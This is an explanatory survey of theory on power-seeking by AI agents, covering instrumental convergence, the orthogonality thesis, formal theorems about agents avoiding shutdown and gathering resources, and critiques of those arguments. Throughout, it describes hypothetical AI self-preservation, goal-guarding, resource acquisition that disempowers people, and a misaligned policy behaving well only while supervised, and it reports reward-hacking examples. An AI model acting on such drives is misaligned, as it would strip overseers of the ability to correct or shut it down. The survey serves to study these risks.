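# Power-seeking by agents with long-run goals, and how precisely they must be aligned

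## Long-run goals, power and alignment: the basic ideas

In the theory of artificial agents, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing hardware, information and staying switched on all count as power. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that a capable agent with long-run goals will tend to seek power almost whatever those goals are, because power helps with nearly all of them. This matters to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) because of the alignment problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes this problem as how to get AI systems to aim at what people value or what is good for them, and not at harmful goals that nobody meant the systems to have. An agent with the wrong goals does more damage when it has more power, which is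 why writers tend to discuss power-seeking and alignment together and why readers easily confuse them.

### Utility functions, policies and horizons

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agents in most of this theory try to make that number as high as possible on average. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each. An agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility is called an expected-utility maximiser. Strictly, it picks a policy, which is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet.

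Suppose an agent runs a small workshop, and its utility is the number of chairs the workshop makes. It can choose between two policies. It can use hand tools throughout and make one chair a day, or it can spend the first two days building a machine. The build works with probability 0.8, in which case the workshop makes three chairs a day from the third day on. If the build fails, the agent goes back to hand tools and one chair a day. Expected output from building is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 chairs a day from the third day on.

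Which policy is better depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes. Over three days, hand tools produce 3 chairs and the machine policy produces 2.6 on average. Over four days, the machine policy averages 5.2 chairs and hand tools produce 4. Over thirty days, the figures are 72.8 and 30.

Theorists often set no last day and instead use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each further time step. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward is the score it receives at each step. Here it is the number of chairs made that day. A chair today counts 1, a chair tomorrow γ, and a chair the day after γ². Hand tools are then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the machine policy is worth 2.6γ²/(1 − γ). The machine policy is worth more when 2.6γ²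 is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.5 the agent keeps using hand tools (2 against 1.3), and at γ = 0.9 it builds the machine (about 21 against 10). A discount factor near 1 therefore has much the same effect as a long horizon.

The machine itself adds nothing to the score. Chairs are this agent's final goal, something it wants for itself, and the machine is an instrumental goal, something it wants because it helps to get something else. Now let the agent count tables instead, with the same rates of output. Every number above stays as it was, and so does the choice to build. (Words like "want" need no inner life behind them. Ngo and colleagues speak of goals where a policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and that is enough for the theory.)

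### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how they came about. The workshop agent has such an objective. They contrast this with a deontological objective, which scores the agent's actions directly. Their example is training a system to imitate people. If the workshop agent were scored on doing what a human carpenter would do at each moment, building the machine would score badly unless the carpenter would build it too. The number of chairs at the end of the month would not affect the score.

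Scoring an agent on outcomes lets a designer reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to cure cancer. But if the agent uses a method the designer would hate, it loses reward only if the outcome reflects that method. How much the outcome reflects depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome. In an example with a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues define the outcome as the whole stream of later observations, including prompts, incoming data and test logs, so an outcome can cover more than the last day.

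Their set-up also separates two functions that ordinary talk of "the AI's goal" runs together. The designer's real preferences over outcomes are one function, which they write r\*. The intended utility function, in the sense that matters for alignment, plays the same part: it is the one the designers or the people concerned want the agent to serve. But the agent acts on a proxy, written r̂, which only approximates r\*. A designer might get r̂ by writing it in code, or by fitting a neural network to a record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent then picks the policy π that maximises

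Σ ρ(o | π) r̂(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and ρ(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under that policy. To find out how well things went for the designer, one puts r\* in the place of r̂ and leaves the policy as it is.

### The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk on the paper, he explained the argument using a chess-playing robot, an example chosen to look harmless (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript, 2009).

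Suppose the robot can alter its own software. It has strong reason to do so, since a faster algorithm or a better way of learning improves every later game. But it also has reason to be careful, because a change that shifted its goals would make its later actions bad by the standard of its present ones. So it will tend to make its goals explicit, as a utility function, and to guard that function. It will protect itself, because it can't play chess if someone switches it off. And it will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions to the guarding of utility functions. For instance, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for costly retribution to its own utility function and let its opponents see the change,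 in order to deter them.

Omohundro justified describing agents with utility functions by appealing to the expected utility theorem from economics. He took this theorem to show that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. He thought a system that inspects and rewrites itself would remove such flaws in advance unless the repair required too many resources.

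Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the underlying idea but changed much around it. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He remarked that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He also saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, since a few do little harm if the agent never expects to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them.

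Bostrom put forward two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent might want only to calculate more decimal places of pi. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis depends heavily on this narrow meaning, because even if there are objective moral facts that would move any fully rational being, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom noted some weak constraints. A very simple system may have no room for very complex motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply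 that giving a powerful agent a chosen goal would be easy. Bostrom thought that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to instil than human-like ones.

If goals can be anything, one might expect behaviour to be unpredictable. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's reply. It holds that attaining certain things would raise the chance of an agent realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

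- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later if it still has them later. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considered this more basic than the survival of any one copy.
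- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

The last item applies even to goals that look modest. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom noted that an agent may not find more resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to expand or if it faces rivals of similar strength. He also noted that a very high discount rate (in the workshop's terms, a γ near 0) strongly discourages investment in new technology. He claimed to predict which instrumental values such agents would pursue, but not the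 particular actions they would take to pursue them.

Bostrom's formulation moves from what would help agents achieve their goals to what agents will do, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names these two claims separately. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the stronger claim that agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Someone who hopes to be paid each month fits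 Goal Pursuit but not this stronger claim.

### Seeking power and misusing it

Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" plays little explicit role in either founding paper. Later writers used it as a general term for survival, resources, information and the rest, and each theorem on the subject uses its own formal definition.

This topic raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether agents with long-run goals seek power, and under what conditions. The second is how closely an agent's utility function must match the intended one for the result to be safe. The third is what changes when the intended utility function assigns value to power or influence itself, for example because people want to keep running their own affairs.

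Suppose a health ministry puts an agent in charge of a twenty-year measles campaign, and the agent's utility function is exactly the intended one. The agent raises money, buys refrigerated trucks, trains nurses and keeps a reserve for unforeseeable outbreaks. A larger budget lets it do more things, so on a broad definition it seeks power, even though its values contain no error and everything it gathers goes to ends the people concerned chose. Bostrom mentions in passing that some people likewise seek additional resources for altruistic aims.

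If the ministry instead used an agent that judged outcomes only by the number of injections given by this evening, the agent would buy no trucks and build no reserve. It would inject whoever was nearest, including children who had already had their doses. Its values would be badly wrong, but it would not seek power. Values can also be wrong in ways that hardly matter. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

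Tarsney lists several different reasons to fear a power-seeking agent of superhuman ability. Humanity might lose its own power, which one may count as a catastrophe in itself. The agent might use its power to achieve final goals that are terrible for people. Or its best means of getting power might be harmful. The fear about final goals doesn't apply to the aligned campaign agent, because its goals are the intended ones by definition. Whether it would ever take control, meaning gain enough power to settle outcomes against the will of the people affected, depends on what the intended utility function contains. If people value deciding things for themselves, the intended function must include that value.

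The remedies differ as well. To prevent power-seeking, designers might shorten an agent's horizon or limit what it can acquire, which can help even when its values are bad. To make sure that an agent uses power as intended, they have to get its values right, or right enough, and can then let it hold power.

### What "close to the intended values" could mean

To say how closely an agent's utility function must match a human's, we need a way to measure the difference between them. The first obstacle is that the same preferences can be written on different scales, so raw scores can differ widely between two agents that want the same thing. If we multiply every score in a utility function by 10 and add 5, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 become 14, 12 and 9, but the agent makes exactly the same choices, including choices between gambles. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value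 under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore put the human's and the agent's functions on one scale, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best.

In their simplest model, Cross and colleagues measure closeness by the share of states on which the two functions agree. Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. People most want both trains to go straight on. Turning one train slows it down, and turning both causes a crash. The table gives their human values and proxy, and adds a second proxy invented for comparison.

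| State | Human value | Proxy in Cross and colleagues | Invented proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The proxy from Cross and colleagues is right on three states out of four and the invented proxy on none, but the largest error is 1.0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Which proxy is more accurate therefore depends on the measure. An agent that maximises the first proxy crashes the trains, while an agent that maximises the second sends both straight on, as people want. So a claim that small errors in values are disastrous (value fragility), or that they are tolerable, has no definite meaning unless it specifies the measure by which the errors are small.

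Some researchers choose a measure because it is linked to regret, which is the amount of intended reward lost by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the intended function. At the junction, regret is 0.9 for the first proxy and 0 for the second. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, and proves an upper limit on regret in terms of it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) does the same with another distance, SRRD.

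Marklund and colleagues measure alignment precision, meaning how close the proxy must be to the true reward function for an acceptable result, by how much a designer has to tell the agent. They calculate how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward function, averaged over all the preferences the designer might have had. Any fixed-length message from which an agent could construct the proxy must be at least as long as this quantity, called the mutual information.

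## Theorems on power-seeking in decision processes

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. Later researchers looked for proofs, and most used Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that fixes the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and dodges ghosts, the state is everything on the screen and the actions are the directions of movement. An optimal policy for a given reward function collects the most discounted reward on average.

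With such a model, a theorist can keep the world fixed and vary the reward. The theorist can then test whether most goals favour power by calculating the share of reward functions for which an optimal policy takes the action that leads to more power. This requires choosing how to measure power and how to count reward functions, and much of the criticism concerns the second choice.

### Regions and resources

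Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, used a simpler relative of the Markov decision process in which nothing happens by chance. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in all the regions, and the actions open to it in a region depend on the resources it sends there. Actions can consume resources or produce them. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and its utility is a sum with one term for each region:

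U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

If one of these terms has the same value whatever happens in its region, the agent is indifferent to that region. If people live there, one might hope that an indifferent agent would leave them alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy extracts something from the region if two conditions hold. First, the region must offer what they call a cheap lunch, a plan that uses only resources the agent can spare, never lowers the agent's stock, and adds to it at some step. Second, the extra resources must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

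They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the four bits in the inhabited region. The region it cares about has four 0s, and each 1 there would be worth one point. If the agent leaves the inhabited region alone, it has to burn two bits in the region it cares about to flip the other two, and it ends with 2 points. If it burns all four inhabited bits, it can flip all four 0s and ends with 4 points.

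A little concern for the inhabitants doesn't change this. Let Δu be the most that the state of the inhabited region can change the agent's utility. If the advantage from the extra resources is greater than Δu, every optimal strategy still takes something from the region. With the numbers above, this happens whenever Δu is less than 2 points.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and the conclusions depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The theorems assume that utility splits into separate terms for separate regions and that the agent always finds the best strategy. They also assume that the agent stands outside its world, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. Whether the real world offers cheap lunches is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it does, since a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules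 of sunlight a day and holds on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. But those figures leave out the resources needed to overcome people who object. Tarsney observes that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or its environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, and this clearly applies to these theorems.

### Power as average optimal value

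Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the regions and the resources and assumed only a finite Markov decision process. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by taking an average over goals. Let V\*_R(s, γ) be the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s when the reward function is R, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. They define

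POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no influence over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right path leads to a corridor, from which the robot can enter room A or room B and stay there. Under D, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. At shutdown the robot gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the corridor it can choose the room with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. So the corridor has a POWER of 2/3 and shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

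These figures depend on D. If D gave rewards only to shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that holds for any starting distribution, and found one by shuffling rewards between states.

There are six ways to assign any three different numbers, say 10, 5 and 0, to the three places where the robot can end up.

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best path for a patient robot |
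|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

If an assignment favours shutdown, as the top row does, swapping its numbers for shutdown and room A gives an assignment that favours room A. Swapping its numbers for shutdown and room B gives one that favours room B. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore produces two that favour going right, and no two starting assignments produce the same one. So at least two thirds of the assignments favour going right. The same holds for any three distinct numbers. If some of the numbers are equal, going right is still at least as good as shutdown in at least two thirds of the assignments.

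A reward function's orbit is the set of all its shuffled versions. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of every orbit favours the larger set of options, and the two-thirds figure comes from a later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli. But the 2021 result covers much more than forks. Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can settle into, such as staying in one state for ever or going round a loop, and let them share no states with the remaining patterns worth considering. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every pattern in D₂ into a pattern in D₁, so that D₁ contains a copy of D₂. Then, for an agent that maximises its average reward per step, at least as many members of any orbit favour D₁ over D₂ as favour D₂ over D₁.

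Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so if the agent could settle into other states instead, avoiding shutdown usually leaves it more long-run options. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If the player goes left and a ghost kills him, he reaches only the "game over" screen, but if he stays alive he can reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's states therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

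An agent that maximises average reward is the limiting case as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0, the robot at the fork compares only the corridor with shutdown, and half the assignments favour each. As γ rises, the final rooms count for more relative to the corridor, and the share of assignments that favour going right rises to two thirds. Turner and colleagues have related theorems for every discount factor, but these require the options to match step by step in time, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. They also show that actions which strictly raise POWER at the limit still raise it when γ is slightly below 1, but they leave open whether the result about optimality also carries over.

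The condition about copies matters too, because having more options isn't enough. Suppose the left path gives outcome x for certain, while the right path offers two gambles, one with a 70% chance of y and a 30% chance of z, and the other with the chances reversed. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the better gamble is worth 9.7 when x is worth 0, 7 when x is worth 9, and 6.3 when x is worth 10. The left path is therefore better in four of the six possible assignments, even though it has only one option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular probabilities like these can make their condition hard to meet.

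They also show that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one of their examples, a state with access to three end states has a POWER of 3/4, and a neighbouring state with access to only two of those three has a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of reward functions, the agent does best to head for the state with less POWER, because the other state is a detour unless the agent wants the third end state.

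### Which goals belong in the count

The permutation argument counts every shuffled version of a goal, but designers try to specify a good reward function rather than draw one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this problem and replied that versions that avoid bad power-seeking may still be hard to find.

Designers also rarely choose a separate number for each state. In practice they reward features they can observe, such as points scored or parcels delivered. Consider a mining robot whose reward is a weighted sum of the iron and coal it holds at the end, and suppose shutdown leaves it with neither. If both weights are negative, no outcome beats shutdown. Swapping the weights doesn't change this, so the permutation argument doesn't apply. But a designer who wants ore is unlikely to choose two negative weights, and if both are positive, the robot does better by staying on and digging.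 Restricting the count to plausible goals can therefore either strengthen the tendency to stay on or remove it, depending on the features and the range of weights people would actually use.

The count also depends on what the goal is about. Suppose an agent in a world without chance acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time. Its first action determines whether it shuts down, and its choices after shutdown have no effect. If its utility function can score complete records of actions and observations, a shuffled goal favours survival no more often than shutdown, because 512 records begin with each. If utility depends only on what the agent observes, all the shutdown records become identical, while up to 512 survival records remain distinct, so the share of shuffled goals that favour survival can reach 512 in 513.

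Convergence of this kind therefore comes partly from a restriction on goals, namely that they ignore the agent's own actions. Consequentialist objectives satisfy that restriction. An objective that scores conduct may not, and then the counting argument gives no reason to expect power-seeking. (It gives no reason to expect the opposite, either.)

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real systems do not find optimal policies. As Turner and colleagues illustrate, there is a policy under which any given person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that person has the power to win. Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

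They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, for example a utility function, and selects an outcome with some probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B, with multiplicity n, if whenever a parameter setting makes A more likely than B, n permutations of that setting make B more likely than A. All the permuted settings must be among those the procedure allows, and different permutations must never produce the same setting. Then, if k settings in an orbit favour A, at least nk favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the settings that favour one or the other favour B. For the robot at the fork, n = 2, which gives the two thirds.

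The theorem applies to every procedure that decides only by the expected utility of outcomes, provided B contains enough copies of A. It even covers a robot that always seeks the worst outcome, which avoids shutdown in four of the six rows of the table because the lowest number in those rows is in room A or room B. A robot that picks one of the three final places at random also avoids shutdown in two runs out of three. This robot has no use for power as a means to anything, and usually goes right only because there are two rooms on the right and one shutdown state on the left. This generality limits what the theorem shows about power. The theorem concerns the number of outcomes on each side, and the usefulness of power enters only through the assumption that power brings more outcomes within reach.

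The result can reverse if one counts immediate actions rather than later consequences. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five actions at the start. If four of them led to death and only climbing down the ladder kept the player alive, a procedure that one can retarget only between immediate actions would tend to pick one of the four and die. A procedure that one can retarget between later consequences would tend to climb down, because most of the consequences follow from that action. Turner and Tadepalli say their theorem gives less cause for concern when a system is retargetable only over actions, and they add that such systems are also less useful.

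Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to connect the theory with learning. Here retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the temple whatever the reward, so nobody can retarget it to the rooms beyond. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If the reward for the key is higher than for the sword, the algorithm may train a policy that stays in the first room. If the two rewards are swapped, the policy leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because an algorithm that can train agents for many tasks can direct them to many outcomes. They call the extension to real-world agents speculation,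 and they write that their results do not prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

Using a theorem about reward functions to infer what trained agents want involves some speculation about what reward does. Turner and Tadepalli note, citing a separate argument of Turner's, that a capable training algorithm does not necessarily produce a policy best understood as pursuing the reward. In many methods, the reward serves to adjust the network's parameters during training, and nothing ensures that the network will keep maximising reward in situations unlike those it trained on. The 2021 theorem applies to a trained system only if the system has something like a reward function that it optimises. The 2022 theorem requires less, but applying it still involves showing that changing the reward would redirect the policy to the outcomes in question.

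### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine this gap between the reward and the goal. They assume that the agent learns some goal in training, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one the trainers used. The trainers do know how the agent behaved in training, so Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's action in every training state is the best one.

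Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always sits at the end of the level, so the set contains both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level, and training does not distinguish between them. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent is in a new state where it can shut down or continue, and it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards of the unfamiliar states, so permuting those rewards gives another reward function in the set. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it may receive the rewards of other states repeatedly by staying in them or returning to them. For example, if the reward is 10 for shutdown and 2 per visit for a reachable room, and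 the agent can expect the equivalent of four visits after discounting, it does better by shutting down, with a total of 10 instead of 8. If the two rewards are swapped, it does better by going to the room, with a total of 40 instead of 2.

The swap works for every reachable state that the agent can revisit more than once in expectation, after discounting. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is nine tenths when n is 9. As γ approaches 1, more states meet this condition.

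Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones. They would like others to relax these assumptions. Their result depends mostly on the random choice of goal, and their CoinRun example casts doubt on that assumption. The CoinRun agent entered new levels still following a simple rule that had worked before, to run to the end, rather than giving unfamiliar states arbitrary values. If learned goals usually extend familiar features to new cases, we should count only those extensions, and the fraction n/(n + 1) need not apply to them.

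### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that even sound theorems of this type would not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He focuses on Turner and colleagues' paper but expects much of his argument to apply to its successors.

One complaint is that the theorems prove the wrong thing. In the wider argument for catastrophe, the claim that agents avoid shutdown is meant to rebut people who think they could simply switch off an agent that was trying to disempower them. It gives no reason to think that an agent would try to disempower them. Nor does the claim that agents seek POWER, because an agent can put itself in the best position to reach its goals when those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues try to link POWER to conflict by conjecturing that optimal policies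 with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they concede that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad adds, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

A defender can reply that disempowering people needn't be a separate aim. If people are able and willing to switch an agent off, removing that ability is one way to avoid shutdown. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also deal with resources directly, and their theorem gives an exact condition: the agent takes resources from the inhabited region when the gain exceeds Δu, which measures how much it cares what happens there. Thorstad can still ask why anyone should expect a capable agent to have a small Δu, since the theorem takes Δu as given.

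Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If one branch of the robot's fork led to a Dreamland of 98 states and the other to two rooms, Dreamland would contain the best final state in 98% of assignments. By the theorem's logic, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay, so designers could easily remove the threat by adding one. But if this prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the conclusion about shutdown loses its support too.

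The best answer, I think one must grant, accepts the second half of this dilemma and changes the count.

An agent with a goal about the outside world has no reason to distinguish one sheep-counting state from another, or either from shutdown, but it does have reason to distinguish the many outcomes it could bring about by acting. If we count only the outcomes that matter differently under plausible goals, Dreamland is again a single option. The argument then depends on a premise about which goals are plausible, and symmetries of the environment cannot establish that premise. Thorstad similarly concludes that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about the agents.

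Thorstad's remaining objection to the theorems is that facts about shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so other arrangements of those values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the analogy of a man who helps an old lady across the street when he could rob her. If robbery, blackmail and murder are all counted among his options, most shuffled versions of his values would favour a crime. This does not mean he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn did not pick his values at random.

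Krakovna and Kramar's model supplies some of what Thorstad finds missing in the 2021 paper, because it includes a training record and shows how much that record can leave open. But the model settles what is left open by a random draw, which is the step he rejects. Ngo and colleagues propose a mechanism instead. A policy with misaligned goals of broad scope would behave well as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, which would reinforce the goals behind the good behaviour. If they are right, training could preserve dangerous goals without depending on chance. They explain how such goals might survive training, but they assume that the policy has already acquired them.

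### The argument from misalignment

Many writers argue informally, without a theorem, that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that these two steps involve different degrees of misalignment, and that slight misalignment is likely but mostly harmless. The second step requires an agent that either gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that loss.

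He accepts the standard examples of training gone wrong. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks that such errors come from simple systems and crude rewards, and that broader training reduces them. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave moral reasons.

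That answer is weak evidence about how the model would act. It shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, while the worry is about agents that understand what people want and pursue something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for such agents, but Thorstad is asking how likely they are.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which gives the version of the argument that Thorstad uses as his model, leaves room for both views. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that systems which plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, act on the incentive to seek power. But he allows that it may not be very hard to train them not to seek power in unintended ways, across a wide enough range of inputs, if developers actively try. He points out that human evolution involved no such effort.

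## Power-seeking in general decision theory

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that collect rewards step by step, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved theirs for agents that move resources between regions. Tarsney asks what can still be shown without either assumption. His agent faces a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance decides at the others with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1.

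A policy for the whole tree fixes the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. From any point in the tree, the agent can reach only some lotteries, and the point is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it can reach. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

### Random goals on a small tree

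Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is. Every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability. The agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others, since a system that is indifferent to everything hardly has goals.

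He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent with a randomly drawn utility function chooses between two options, one of which gives more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution over utility functions that meets the conditions.

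Suppose an agent decides the future of a valley that can become forest, farmland or a lake. If it goes left, a coin toss decides between forest and farmland. If it goes right, it can choose between the same coin toss and flooding the valley. Let F, A and L be the agent's utilities for forest, farmland and lake. The left branch is worth (F + A)/2, and the right branch is worth the larger of (F + A)/2 and L. The right branch is therefore never worth less than the left, whatever the agent wants, because the agent can always choose not to flood the valley.

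The right branch isn't always worth more, though. If the three utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order, four of the six orders make the right branch strictly better, and the other two leave the agent indifferent. If indifferent agents toss a coin, five in six agents go right. With utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, four in six do. The share depends on the distribution but always exceeds one half, so convergence here is strict but not absolute.

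Absolute convergence requires the extra power to help with every goal. Suppose the left branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while the right branch lets the agent raise any one outcome to 0.4 and leaves the others at 0.3. The left branch is then worth the average utility, and the right branch is worth 0.9 times the average plus 0.1 times the highest, which is more unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes. With utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the right branch is worth 0.58 and the left about 0.53, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 8% of getting the worst outcome in order to go right.

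These two cases illustrate the first two of Tarsney's four definitions of power. The other two allow comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes by first relabelling the outcomes.

| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries lie inside A's range, with room on every side | absolute |
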